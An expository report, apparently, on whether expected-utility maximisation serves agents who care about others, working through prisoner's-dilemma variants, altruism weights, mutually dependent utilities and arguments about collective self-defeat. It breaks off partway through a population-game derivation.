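# Expected-utility maximisation for agents who care about others' welfare

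## Expected utility, concern for others, and what it means to be unable to bargain

Expected-utility maximisation is the standard rule in decision theory for choosing when outcomes are uncertain. An agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each act open to her, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the act with the highest total. The textbook setting is one person facing chance, such as the weather, a lottery ticket or a risky investment. People who agree on all the mathematics disagree about whether the rule is also sound for several people who affect one another by their choices and care how the others fare.

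O. Henry's short story "The Gift of the Magi" illustrates the difficulty. Della and Jim, a poor couple, each want to give the other a good Christmas. Della sells her hair to buy a chain for Jim's watch, but Jim, without telling her, has sold the watch to buy combs for her hair. If all either of them wants is for the other to have something to enjoy, both will regret the outcome, although either sacrifice alone would have worked. The economist John Kay, in *The Gift of the Magi*, treats the story as a coordination problem in which each gift succeeds only if the recipient keeps the possession it is meant for, which the giver cannot guarantee.

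That supposition is open to dispute. Kay himself thinks the evening was no tragedy, because the sacrifices deepened the couple's love. *The Altruists' Dilemma* (2004) likewise argues that Mathiesen, who had built an altruistic variant of the best-known game in the field, misread the story. If Della and Jim value the gesture itself, they got a good result, and a table that gives it a very low utility is wrong. This dispute is about what belongs in a utility, not about whether people should maximise their utilities once the numbers are right.

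### Lotteries and the axioms

A lottery, in decision theory, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked in 1944 what an agent's preferences among lotteries must be like for expected utility to describe them. Their answer consists of four conditions, or axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out along these lines:

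- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B for sure.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery. (If she prefers tea to coffee, she prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.)

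Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility,

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … ,

where O₁, O₂ and so on are the possible outcomes of lottery L and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities. She need not do any sums. The claim is only that her preferences have the same pattern as those of someone who does.

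The four conditions do not restrict what the outcomes are about. Suppose a woman cares only about her brother's health, and there are three possible outcomes: he stays ill, recovers partly, or recovers fully. We can measure her utilities by offering her a choice between a certain partial recovery and a gamble between full recovery and continued illness, then adjusting the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of full recovery is 3/4, and we assign utility 0 to continued illness and 1 to full recovery, then partial recovery has utility 3/4. She maximises expected utility in the same sense as an investor does, even though her own comfort does not enter the calculation.

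The zero and the unit in that example were arbitrary. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 would represent her preferences equally well, since 4 is three-quarters of the way from 1 to 5. So the theorem fixes the relative distances between one person's outcomes but gives no way to compare them with anyone else's. Her brother might have the same 3/4 and care far more, or far less, about the outcomes, and no choice among lotteries would reveal the difference. Any formula that adds one person's welfare to another's therefore needs a common scale that the theorem doesn't provide. This includes the common formula in which an altruist's utility is her own payoff plus some fraction α of the other person's.

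Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, since a person may have no view on whether making two more people literate is better than letting two more people reach sixty. Transitivity has a well-known practical defence. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, B for C and C for A, paying a little for at least one of the swaps, and end up with what she started with and less money. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would never risk their lives for $10, though as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Independence is the most contested of the four axioms, and some of the objections to it involve people who care about fairness.

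There is also a gap between the theorem and its use in games, because von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed lotteries with known probabilities, and Della does not know the probability that Jim will sell his watch. Leonard Savage closed part of this gap in 1954 with axioms under which an agent's preferences yield both a utility function and a set of probabilities that represent her beliefs. In his framework, the agent is uncertain about "states of the world", features over which she has no control. Applying this framework to a game means treating the other person's choice as the state. Della forms a belief about what Jim will do, takes it as given, and picks her best act, which this report calls separate maximisation.

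The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it, since only the person will try to anticipate the kick. The representation theorems establish that an agent with consistent preferences can be described as maximising something, but they don't settle how she should reason about someone who is reasoning about her, or whether she can legitimately treat that person like the weather. Two people can therefore accept every axiom and still disagree about separate maximisation.

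### Two meanings of "egoistic"

A person's payoff measures how well she fares in an outcome, leaving out any concern she has for others. Her utility measures how much she prefers the outcome, with all her concerns included. An egoist in the everyday sense, someone who cares only about herself, is an agent whose utility is just her own payoff.

But writers also call an agent egoistic merely because she maximises her own utility, whatever that utility contains. The woman with the sick brother is an egoist only in this sense. Schmidtz (2009), in *Reasons for Altruism*, describes a standard model on which rational choice consists of maximising one's utility, and recent writers usually read utility as the satisfaction of preferences. This makes it easy to conflate the two senses and say that the altruist, too, is only satisfying her own preferences and so is serving herself. Schmid (2010), in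 *Philosophical Egoism*, observes that people have often argued in this way that apparent altruism is a special form of egoism, and he traces the habit to egoism's easier fit with the usual theories of behaviour. Technical vocabulary can also mislead, as when the Stanford entry on game theory glosses utility as a ranking of an agent's "subjective welfare", which a newcomer could easily take to mean the agent's own comfort.

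The step is a bad one. Every preference belongs to somebody, but it does not follow that every preference is about its owner.

Much of the dispute over expected utility among altruists comes from this ambiguity, which leads to two opposite mistakes. The argument that the rule is not for altruists, because maximising your own utility is egoistic and altruists are not egoists, switches from one meaning of "utility" to the other partway through. The opposite argument is that because an altruist's utility already includes other people's welfare, a group of altruists who each maximise cannot end up with the bad outcomes that egoists can. This may be true under some conditions, but it does not follow from the definition of utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that people who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may all achieve less than if they had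 not pursued them individually.

An army of brave soldiers is an example. Each soldier would prefer that everyone stand and fight, but would rather run than die pointlessly in a line that has already broken. If every soldier expects the others to run, they all run, even though none of them wanted that outcome. *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) uses a simple model to argue that concern for others can even create coordination problems that selfish agents would not have had.

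### Three small games

Van Damme (2015) defines a game as a situation in which several decision makers, each with their own objectives, jointly determine the outcome. The most studied game is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story that gave them their name. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent counts as "cooperating" with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as "defecting".

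The general version has two players, two acts and four possible payoffs. T is what a player gets for defecting on a cooperator, R what each gets when both cooperate, P what each gets when both defect, and S what a player gets for cooperating with a defector. Three sets of numbers are enough to separate the main views about altruists who maximise:

| Player's act | Other's act | Player's payoff | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
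|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | T | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Defect | Defect | P | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The games are symmetric, so one table gives the payoffs for both players. The numbers are payoffs, not utilities, and they assume a common scale for comparing people, which the theorem does not provide. In Games 1 and 2, T > R > P > S, which defines a prisoner's dilemma. In Game 3, P is larger than R, so two players who both "cooperate" do worse than two who both "defect", and these words are only labels for the acts.

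Game 1 uses the same payoffs as New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose an egoist thinks the other player will cooperate with probability q. She expects 3q if she cooperates and 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q if she defects. Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is positive for any q, so she doesn't need to estimate what the other player will do. Game theorists say that defecting strictly dominates cooperating. If both players are egoists, both defect and each gets 1.

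Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only her own. If one player switched to cooperating while the other still defected, her payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium. If both players were cooperating, either could go from 3 to 5 by defecting, and if only one were cooperating, she could go from 0 to 1 by defecting.

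Yet both players would be better off if both cooperated, since each would get 3. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Using a shared coin toss to decide who defects on whom would be worse for both than mutual cooperation, since each would expect only 2.5. The result does not require comparing the players' payoffs with each other, because each player's reasoning uses only her own.

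When agents are altruists, we need to say whether "better off" refers to payoffs or to utilities. Suppose Della gives up something worth 1 to her and 3 to Jim, and each of them counts the other's payoff half as much as their own. Her payoff falls by 1, but her utility rises by 0.5 and Jim's rises by 2.5. The gift is therefore a Pareto improvement in utilities but not in payoffs. For egoists the two measures are the same, which is one reason Game 1 is easy.

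Della and Jim's Christmas has a different structure from Game 1. It is not an equilibrium for both to sell their treasures, because Della would have kept her hair had she known that Jim had sold his watch. On Kay's reading, the story has more than one equilibrium, each with one person selling and the other keeping, and the couple reached none of them. The egoists in Game 1 always reach their only equilibrium. Each makes the best reply to what the other does, so they can regret only the pair of choices, which neither of them controlled.

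### Unable to bargain

Players are unable to bargain when they cannot communicate or make binding agreements or side payments before they act.

Communication means that the players can exchange messages, for example to announce a plan, ask about the other's, or agree on who does what. In Game 1 this alone changes nothing for egoists, because a player who believes the other will cooperate still gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Communication looks more likely to help Della and Jim, although Kay doubts it would, since each might have insisted on being the one to make the sacrifice.

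A binding agreement is a promise that somebody will enforce. Two egoists in Game 1 would sign a contract to cooperate, because it gives each of them 3 points instead of 1, provided that the penalty for breaking it exceeds the 2 points a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. Armies that shoot deserters rely on the same logic, because the threat makes running away at least as dangerous as staying to fight.

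Side payments are transfers between players that change the payoffs of their acts. Suppose each player in Game 1 deposits 2.5 with a third party, who gives it to the other player if that player cooperates and returns it otherwise. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each still gets 3. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 and the cooperator gets 0 + 2.5 = 2.5. If both defect, each still gets 1. Cooperating is now better than defecting whether the other player cooperates (3 against 2.5) or defects (2.5 against 1), and neither player has had to promise anything about her own act.

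Players who cannot bargain may still know each other's payoffs, how much the other cares about them, and that the other is rational and knows the same about them. Standard game theory assumes most of this. The players also meet only once. In a repeated game, a player can reward or punish what the other did last time, which can partly substitute for a contract. Without bargaining or repeated play, the players can rely only on the rule each uses to decide, so this case is a good test of whether "maximise your expected utility" is sound advice.

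Critics who say that expected-utility maximisation fails altruists may mean any of three things. The first is collective self-defeat, in which altruists who all successfully maximise expected utility may each do worse by their own aims than if none of them had. The second is that an agent who cares about equality in people's chances, rather than in their results, may have preferences that violate the independence axiom, at least on the usual description of the outcomes. The third is that a planner who adds up the utilities of people who care about one another may be double counting, because a much-loved person's welfare enters the total through her own utility and again through the utility of everyone who loves her. An enforceable contract could solve the first problem but not the other two.

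## The view that nothing fails if others' welfare is in the utility function

The simplest reply to the charge that expected-utility maximisation fails altruists is that the critics have probably given them an egoist's utility function. The axioms don't specify what an agent cares about. If she cares how another person fares, that person's payoff belongs in her utility function, and when she maximises expected utility, she acts on that concern as strongly as she feels it.

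Jamison's *Games with Synergistic Preferences* (2011) applies this diagnosis to the prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists agree that no rational player knowingly chooses a strictly dominated act, yet people who play the game once often cooperate. Jamison thinks economists misapply the theory by treating each player's own reward as her final preference, when she may also care about the other player. The players in his model are ordinary expected-utility maximisers, and he changes only the numbers in the payoff table.

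### How much altruism it takes

Suppose an agent's utility is her own payoff plus α times the other player's payoff, where α is her altruism weight. An egoist has α = 0, and an agent with α = 1 counts the other player's payoff as much as her own.

If the other player cooperates, she can cooperate too, so that both get R, or defect, so that she gets T and the other gets S. Cooperating is at least as good for her when

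R + αR ≥ T + αS, which means α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

The top of the fraction is what she gives up by not defecting, and the bottom is what the other player gains from her restraint. If the other player defects, cooperating is at least as good when

S + αT ≥ P + αP, which means α ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

Again the fraction is her cost divided by the other's gain. The three games have these thresholds:

| | Cooperate with a cooperator if α is at least | Cooperate with a defector if α is at least |
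|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Game 2 | 1/4 | 3/2 |
| Game 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |

The view's best case is Game 1, where an agent whose weight is above 2/3 does better by cooperating whatever the other player does. (At exactly 2/3 she is indifferent if the other cooperates.) If α = 1, her utility is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. If she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability q, she expects 5 + q from cooperating and 2 + 3q from defecting. Cooperating is better by 3 − 2q, which is positive for any q, so, like the egoist, she doesn't need to predict what the other player will do. Two such agents each get a payoff of 3, where two egoists get 1, and they need no messages, contracts or payments.

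Game 3 also favours the view. Agents with any weight below 3/2 "defect" there, which is the better result for both.

With weights between the two thresholds, an agent's best act depends on what she expects the other player to do. In Game 1 with α = 0.5, she maximises her expected utility by cooperating only if she thinks the other player's chance of cooperating is at most 2/3. In Game 2 the thresholds come in the opposite order, so an agent with a weight between them wants to match the other player, and two altruists can end up choosing matching acts that are bad for both.

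Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, uses the same model and derives the same two fractions, but part of his result appears to be reversed. In his proposition, when P − S is larger than T − R, as in Game 2, players cooperate if altruism is low and defect if it is high. But at α = 0 the players are egoists in a prisoner's dilemma, so defecting dominates, and once α exceeds both thresholds, both inequalities above favour cooperating. Hashidate also states the conditions in terms of the opponent's altruism, although whether an act dominates depends only on the player's own weight. The opponent's weight matters when players randomise, because each must keep the other indifferent.

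UVA Magazine's *love among equations* reports that two economists, Friedberg and Stern, estimated the average α between spouses at about 0.1 while trying to explain divorce rates. At that weight, a husband would give up one unit of his own happiness to make his wife ten units happier. If the estimate carried over to Game 1, the average married couple would both defect. It comes from one model of marriage and may not carry over, but it suggests that putting other people's welfare into the utility function is not enough unless the weight is large enough for the game at hand.

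### Keeping personal and altruistic preferences apart

Even people who care a great deal about each other can go wrong by confusing the two kinds of number. In *Altruistic Utility Functions for Joint Decisions*, Bell and Keeney (2009) describe Joan and Dan, who must choose between a Brazilian, a French and a Thai restaurant. Each wants to please the other, and each guesses that the other likes French food best and Thai food least. Joan suggests the French restaurant, and Dan agrees because he assumes she wants to go there. Over dinner they discover that both would have preferred the Thai restaurant.

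Bell and Keeney argue that people in this position fail to separate their personal ("egotistical") preferences from their altruistic ones. Joan's suggestion already included her guess about Dan, and Dan mistook it for a report of her own taste. A defender of expected utility can accept this, because Joan and Dan each did the best they could given a false belief. The remedy is for each to report a personal preference and let the other add the altruism.

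Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, ask when such a combination of personal preferences is possible at all. They work with value functions, which rank outcomes that are certain, and they leave the extension to gambles for later work. Their theorems therefore supplement von Neumann and Morgenstern's without replacing it. They count a preference as altruistic if it always favours an outcome that is better for one person and no worse for the other. Under their conditions, Joan's ranking takes the form

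V₁ = w₁₁v₁ + w₁₂v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ measure how good the outcome is for Joan and for Dan personally, and the w's are the weights she gives them. Dan's ranking uses the same v₁ and v₂ with weights of his own.

This form requires two substantive assumptions. The first, which Simon and colleagues call midvalue consistency, is that Joan and Dan agree about what counts as an equal improvement. If Joan thinks that going from a bad meal to a decent one helps Dan as much as going from a decent one to a superb one, Dan must think so too. The second is that an agent's trade-offs are separable, meaning that in a group of three or more, the rate at which she would trade one person's outcome against another's cannot depend on how the others are doing. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes explicit concern for equality, so their theorems do not cover every kind of other-regarding preference.

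The theorems also make the lack of a common scale for comparing people less of a problem for the individual altruist. The ratio of Joan's two weights is the rate at which she would trade her good for Dan's. An analyst can find it by asking what she would give up for him, without first establishing whose pleasures are objectively bigger. The analyst would need to establish that only to add Joan's utility to Dan's.

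The modeller must also choose whether to count what the other person wants or what would be good for him. Friedman, in *The Economics of Altruism*, explains that Gary Becker's model puts the beneficiary's utility into the altruist's utility function, so the altruist wants for the beneficiary whatever the beneficiary wants for himself. This model leaves out a parent who wants her son to have what he *should* want. Her preferences can still satisfy the axioms, but her utility function has to include his diet or education directly.

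### Utilities that refer to each other

If Becker's altruist cares about someone who also cares about her, each one's utility depends on the other's. Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989) poses this as a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other. Romeo enjoys his spaghetti, which pleases Juliet, which pleases Romeo, and so on. Jamison argues that altruists of this kind are the consistent ones, because if Romeo is glad because Juliet is happy, all her happiness should count, including the part that comes from him.

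Let x₁ and x₂ be Romeo's and Juliet's payoffs, and let each add some fraction of the other's utility:

u₁ = x₁ + a·u₂ and u₂ = x₂ + b·u₁.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives u₁ = x₁ + a·x₂ + ab·u₁. Collecting the u₁ terms, we get

u₁ = (x₁ + a·x₂)/(1 − ab).

So the circular definitions of utility have a solution. With a = b = 0.5, Romeo's utility is (x₁ + 0.5x₂)/0.75. If both cooperate in Game 1, each has a payoff of 3 and a utility of 4.5/0.75 = 6. We can also reach 6 step by step, as Jamison does in his general model, by starting with utilities equal to payoffs and repeatedly updating each person's utility to take account of the other's. The utilities run 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and so on, approaching 6, with each increase half the size of the last.

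As long as ab is below 1, dividing by 1 − ab changes the size of Romeo's utilities but not their order. He therefore makes the same choices as someone who cares about Juliet's *payoff* with weight a, so the thresholds in the table also apply to him.

The formula fails when ab reaches 1. At a = b = 0.9, mutual cooperation in Game 1 already gives each player a utility of 30. At a = b = 1, the equations require x₁ + x₂ = 0, so no pair of utilities satisfies them unless the payoffs happen to cancel. When ab exceeds 1, a solution exists again but makes no sense. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) discusses an example from Pearce in which both weights are 2. The formula becomes u₁ = −(x₁ + 2x₂)/3, so two people who enjoy their dinners and love each other are worse off the better they eat. Jamison avoids this by defining utilities as the limit of the step-by-step process, which in this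 case grows without bound, and by requiring weights between −1 and 1. For the two-person formula, only the product of the weights matters, so Romeo can weigh Juliet's utility at 2 if she weighs his at 0.25.

The condition gets stricter with larger groups. In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) used the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices to determine when such a system yields a unique utility function for each person over the possible allocations. The matrix has a row and a column for each person, with 1 in each diagonal cell and minus each person's weight on each other person in the remaining cells. As Simon and colleagues report it, Bergstrom's requirement amounts to all the principal minors being positive. A principal minor is the determinant of the matrix left after deleting any set of people from both the rows and the columns. For two people, the requirement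 reduces to 1 − ab > 0.

Three friends who each give each of the others' utilities a weight of 0.5 fail the test, although any two of them would pass it. If all three have the same payoff x, each one's utility u must satisfy u = x + 0.5u + 0.5u, which is impossible unless x is zero. In a group of n people with equal weights, each weight must be below 1/(n − 1), so the spouses' weight of 0.1 would be too high in a group of eleven.

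People in larger groups are also more altruistic than their stated weights suggest. If three friends each give the others' utilities a weight of 0.25, each counts another's payoff at 1/3 of her own, because helping one friend also pleases the third.

Simon and colleagues work through the example of a couple choosing how spicy their dinner should be. He likes spice and she doesn't. He gives 0.2 of the weight to his own enjoyment and 0.8 to her overall value, while she splits hers equally between her own enjoyment and his overall value. Solving the equations gives a weight of 2/3 on her enjoyment of the food for him, but only 1/6 on his enjoyment for her, because most of the overall value she counts at a half is his concern for her. On a scale from 0 to 1, his ideal spiciness is now about 0.06 and hers is 0.01. They have come very close but still disagree, and Simon and colleagues show that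 people with different tastes always will in this additive model.

Jamison also reports, surprisingly, that it takes less altruism to cooperate with an egoist than with another altruist. He explains that an altruist whose partner defects takes some comfort in the partner's gain, so the defection hurts her less. The result depends on his scaling, in which each type's weights also add up to one. An altruist's own payoff therefore counts for only half in her utility, so a gift to her raises her utility less, and the giver benefits less from it. If everyone's own payoff has a weight of 1, as in the equations for Romeo and Juliet, the difference disappears.

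According to Simon and colleagues, Bell and Keeney argue that an altruist should count only the other person's personal value, because counting his altruistic value as well leads to an infinite regress and to double counting. Simon and colleagues reply that one can solve the equations simultaneously, which deals with the regress. Double counting does little harm when a single person is choosing, since she ends up with some exchange rate between her own welfare and the other person's, and she can check whether it is the one she wants. It is a more serious worry for someone who adds up several people's utilities.

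### Where separate maximisation cannot go wrong

Ray and Vohra prove the most ambitious result on this side of the debate. They consider situations in which each person's utility depends only on her own act and on other people's utilities. If the utilities are also well behaved, in roughly the sense just described, and vary continuously with one another, then every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

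The case of Romeo and Juliet shows why. Suppose Romeo's payoff depends only on what he eats and Juliet's only on what she eats. Each does best by choosing the dinner they enjoy most, which is also the best thing they can do for the other, so they have nothing to coordinate. More surprisingly, the theorem also holds for people who hate each other, and for groups with any mixture of love and hate.

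Ray and Vohra do not claim that such situations are common, and the prisoner's dilemma is not among them, because in Game 1 a player's payoff depends directly on whether the other cooperates. One can write the game in the required form, but only with utility functions that are badly behaved or discontinuous. Della and Jim are in the same position, since a watch chain is useless to Jim once he has sold the watch, however happy Della is. Altruists may still do well in such games, as two agents with α = 1 do in Game 1, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

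Becker's Rotten Kid Theorem, which Friedman explains, extends the optimistic view to groups in which most people are selfish. Suppose a mother cares about her children and gives them money, and her selfish son can spend $1,000 of his own to raise her income by $2,000. He should do it, because she will share the larger total and leave him better off. For the same reason, he shouldn't kick his sister unless the fun is worth more to him than avoiding the kick is worth to her. His mother doesn't need to know who did the kicking, as long as she can see how happy the children are. But the argument works only if she is already making transfers and can adjust them afterwards, so it doesn't apply to one-shot games without side payments.

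### The charge of emptiness

If a utility function can include any concern, maximising it may be compatible with any behaviour. Hodgson (2025), in *Altruism and morality*, makes this objection in an essay on the economist Herbert Gintis, who thought that people often have other-regarding preferences and that utility maximisation should still be a central tool for studying them. If someone picks an option worth $4 over one worth $5, an economist can always suppose that she enjoys losing. Since nobody can observe utility, no evidence could show that she isn't maximising it. Hodgson adds that economists have applied the same analysis to rats and even bacteria, which suggests to him that it contains nothing specific to human motives.

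Hodgson argues that utility maximisation is incompatible with altruism. On the traditional definition, an altruist helps others at a possible net cost to herself, whereas a utility maximiser never willingly accepts a loss of utility. Some economists say that the giver gets a "warm glow" that outweighs the cost, but Hodgson thinks this only makes her an egoist who enjoys giving.

This second argument again relies on the ambiguity in "egoistic". Consider an agent with α = 1 who cooperates with a defector in Game 1. Her payoff falls from 1 to 0, which is a real loss, and the other player's rises from 1 to 5. Her utility rises from 2 to 5, but this only means that she prefers this outcome. She need not feel any pleasure, and nobody has compensated her. Hodgson distinguishes payoffs from utilities but then treats utility as something its owner gains or loses.

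The complaint that the theory cannot be falsified is stronger. Gintis and Helbing conceded, in a passage Hodgson quotes, that the model "expresses but does not explain individual preferences". Particular versions of it do make testable predictions. In Game 1, for example, someone who cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors would need an altruism weight of at least 2/3 and at most 1/4, which is impossible, so if people reliably behave that way, the altruism-weight model is wrong about them. A defender could respond by adding a taste for reciprocity. Hodgson would then say, as he does of Becker's work, that all the predictions come from the added assumptions rather than from the maximising. I see no good answer to this objection if utility maximisation is meant to explain why people help each other.

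The permissiveness of the axioms matters less if the question is what an altruist should do. An agent deciding how to act already has some idea of what she cares about, and doesn't need the rule to explain why. Hodgson allows that utility maximisation may be useful as a preliminary framework. But the same permissiveness weakens the claim that nothing fails. An agent with α = 0.1 and one with α = 1 both satisfy the axioms, but only the second cooperates in Game 1, so satisfying the axioms cannot be what makes a group of altruists do well.

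## The view that altruists who maximise separately defeat their own aims

If both members of a couple with an altruism weight of 0.1 defect in Game 1, a defender of expected utility can blame their weak altruism. But critics of separate maximisation argue that altruists can do badly even by their own altruistic standards, and that caring more sometimes makes things worse.

Derek Parfit gave this charge its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he asked whether moral theories could be collectively self-defeating. Almeida (1999), in *Too Much (And Not Enough) of a Good Thing*, uses a stricter test than the definition of collective self-defeat given earlier, because it also requires certainty that everyone will do worse. Altruists do worse only if their utility falls, so a drop in payoffs is not enough. The certainty condition distinguishes groups of altruists who cannot avoid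 a bad outcome from those who only risk one.

Each of the three games causes trouble at a different altruism weight. The table gives a player's utility, her own payoff plus α times the other's:

| Player's act | Other's act | Game 1, α = 1/2 | Game 2, α = 1 | Game 3, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 4.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
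| Defect | Defect | 1.5 | 6 | 9 |

### Half-hearted altruism

In Game 1 with α = 1/2, each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Against a defector, cooperating gives her 2.5 and defecting 1.5. Against a cooperator, defecting gives her 5 and cooperating 4.5. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one player cooperates and gets a payoff of 0 while the other defects and gets 5. Since the players are in identical positions, neither can work out which role is hers.

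In the only other equilibrium, which is mixed, each player cooperates with probability 2/3. As noted earlier, a player with this weight is indifferent between her two acts when the other player cooperates with that probability. Both players cooperate with probability 4/9, exactly one does with probability 4/9, and neither does with probability 1/9. The average payoff is 4/9 × 3 + 4/9 × 2.5 + 1/9 × 1, or about 2.56.

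Two egoists would get 1 each, so altruism helps a great deal here. But the players still expect less than the 3 they would each get if both cooperated, and each has an expected utility of 3.83 instead of 4.5.

Talking does little to close the gap. Tossing a coin over who defects gives each player an average of only 2.5, slightly less than the mixed equilibrium. A trusted go-between who advises each player privately can do better. Half the time he tells both to cooperate, and otherwise he tells one, chosen at random, to defect and the other to cooperate. A player told to cooperate then believes the other will cooperate with probability 2/3, which makes her just willing to obey, and the average payoff rises to 2.75. To get 3 every time, the players need a binding agreement or side payments. For side payments to work, altruists need a transfer of only a little over 1 from the other player to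 anyone who cooperates, whereas egoists need a little over 2.

Game 1 fits Corts's claim in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* that altruism can create coordination problems, but the egoists in that game avoid such problems only because they are sure to reach the worst outcome. In an example from Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, altruism can leave players worse off than egoism would. Two players each choose C or D. If they choose the same act, they get $9 each. If they choose differently, the one who chose C gets $10 and the other gets nothing. C is dominant for egoists, so they are certain to get $9 each. Players who value each other's money as much as their own care only that the acts match, and they have no reason to prefer one match to the other. If each picks at random, they average $7 each, though they could get $9 each if one told the other beforehand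 which act to expect.

### Lower welfare without a coordination problem

Corts also claims that when agents care somewhat about others but give their own welfare more weight, total welfare may be lower than among selfish agents, even if they have no trouble coordinating.

One altruist acting alone cannot bring this about. Suppose she gives up an amount c of her own payoff so that the other person gains g. She does so only if αg is at least c. If α is at most 1, g must then be at least c, so the total payoff does not fall. The loss must therefore come from how the other person responds.

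The following game, which is not Corts's own, shows how. Ann can fence her meadow or leave it open. Her neighbour Ben must decide at the same time whether to keep a few goats or many. The cells give Ann's payoff and then Ben's:

| | Ben keeps a few | Ben keeps many |
|---|---|---|
| Ann fences | 8, 4 | 5, 0 |
| Ann leaves it open | 7, 7 | 0, 11 |

If both are egoists, Ann fences whatever Ben does, and Ben, who can predict this, keeps a few goats. Their payoffs total 12. If both have α = 1/2, Ann prefers to leave the meadow open in either case, by 10.5 to 10 if Ben keeps a few goats and by 5.5 to 5 if he keeps many. Ben gains 4 from the extra goats and Ann loses 7, but he counts her loss as only 3.5, so he keeps many. The total drops to 11. With α = 1, Ann still leaves the meadow open but Ben keeps only a few goats, and the total is 14.

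Each pair has exactly one equilibrium, so nobody has failed to coordinate. Ann is kind enough to open the meadow, but Ben doesn't care enough to spare it.

This isn't collective self-defeat, however, because Ben does better by his own aims than in the egoists' outcome. His utility rises from 8 to 11, while Ann's falls from 10 to 5.5. A critic who cares about total welfare can still object to the result. It would help if Ann offered Ben 2 to keep only a few goats. He would accept, since his utility would then be 11.5 instead of 11, and she would still prefer to leave the meadow open.

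### Full altruism and the worse equilibrium

Altruists can defeat their own aims even when they care about each other's payoffs as much as their own. In Game 2 with α = 1, each player's utility is the sum of the payoffs, so both want the same thing. The sum is 8 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 6 if neither does. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, because a player who switches alone lowers the sum from 6 to 5. A player does best to cooperate only if she thinks the other's chance of cooperating is at least 1/4. If both players think the chance is lower than that, both will defect and get 3 each, when they could have had 4 each.

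Almeida shows that impartial agents face this risk whenever mutual defection has a larger total payoff than one-sided defection. He also shows how an outsider can create the risk. In his three-person example, everyone gets 5 if all cooperate. If the third person is an egoist, she defects, and the other two get 3 each if both cooperate, 4 each if both defect, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. Two egoists would both defect and get 4 each. Two people who care about each other as much as themselves could get stuck cooperating at 3 each, because if only one of them switched to defecting, their total would fall from 6 to 5, even though it would rise to 8 if both switched.

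Hayward's *Doing Our “Best”?* describes a realistic case with many people. Henry wants to do as much good as he can and asks an advisory organisation whether he should campaign for political reform. The organisation replies that reform would be immensely valuable but needs a great many people, and too few are likely to join, so he should take a well-paid job and donate to effective charities. Henry then realises that many of his able, altruistic peers have received the same advice. Reform is unlikely largely because the people who might have worked for it have all reasoned that it is unlikely. Hayward calls this the Altruist's Dilemma, a name that sociologists had already given to a different game.

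Communication is a good remedy for two players with α = 1 in Game 2. A player who planned to defect would want the other to defect too, since the sum is 6 if both do and 5 if only one does, so she has no motive to say "I'll cooperate" unless she means it. With weights below 2/3, the message is less trustworthy, because a defector then prefers the other to cooperate and might lie.

Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, study a similar trap in a large population. Some people are selfish, and the rest are altruists who choose whichever act would raise total welfare. They call it "altruistic perversity" when equilibrium welfare is lower than it would be if everyone were selfish. They prove that this requires enough altruists and a welfare function that is convex in the share of people who cooperate, which means roughly that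 the curve bends upwards. Strict convexity means that R + P is greater than S + T, which is true in Game 2 but not in Games 1 and 3.

If a share u of the population cooperates in Game 2, the average payoff is

W(u) = 2u² − u + 3.

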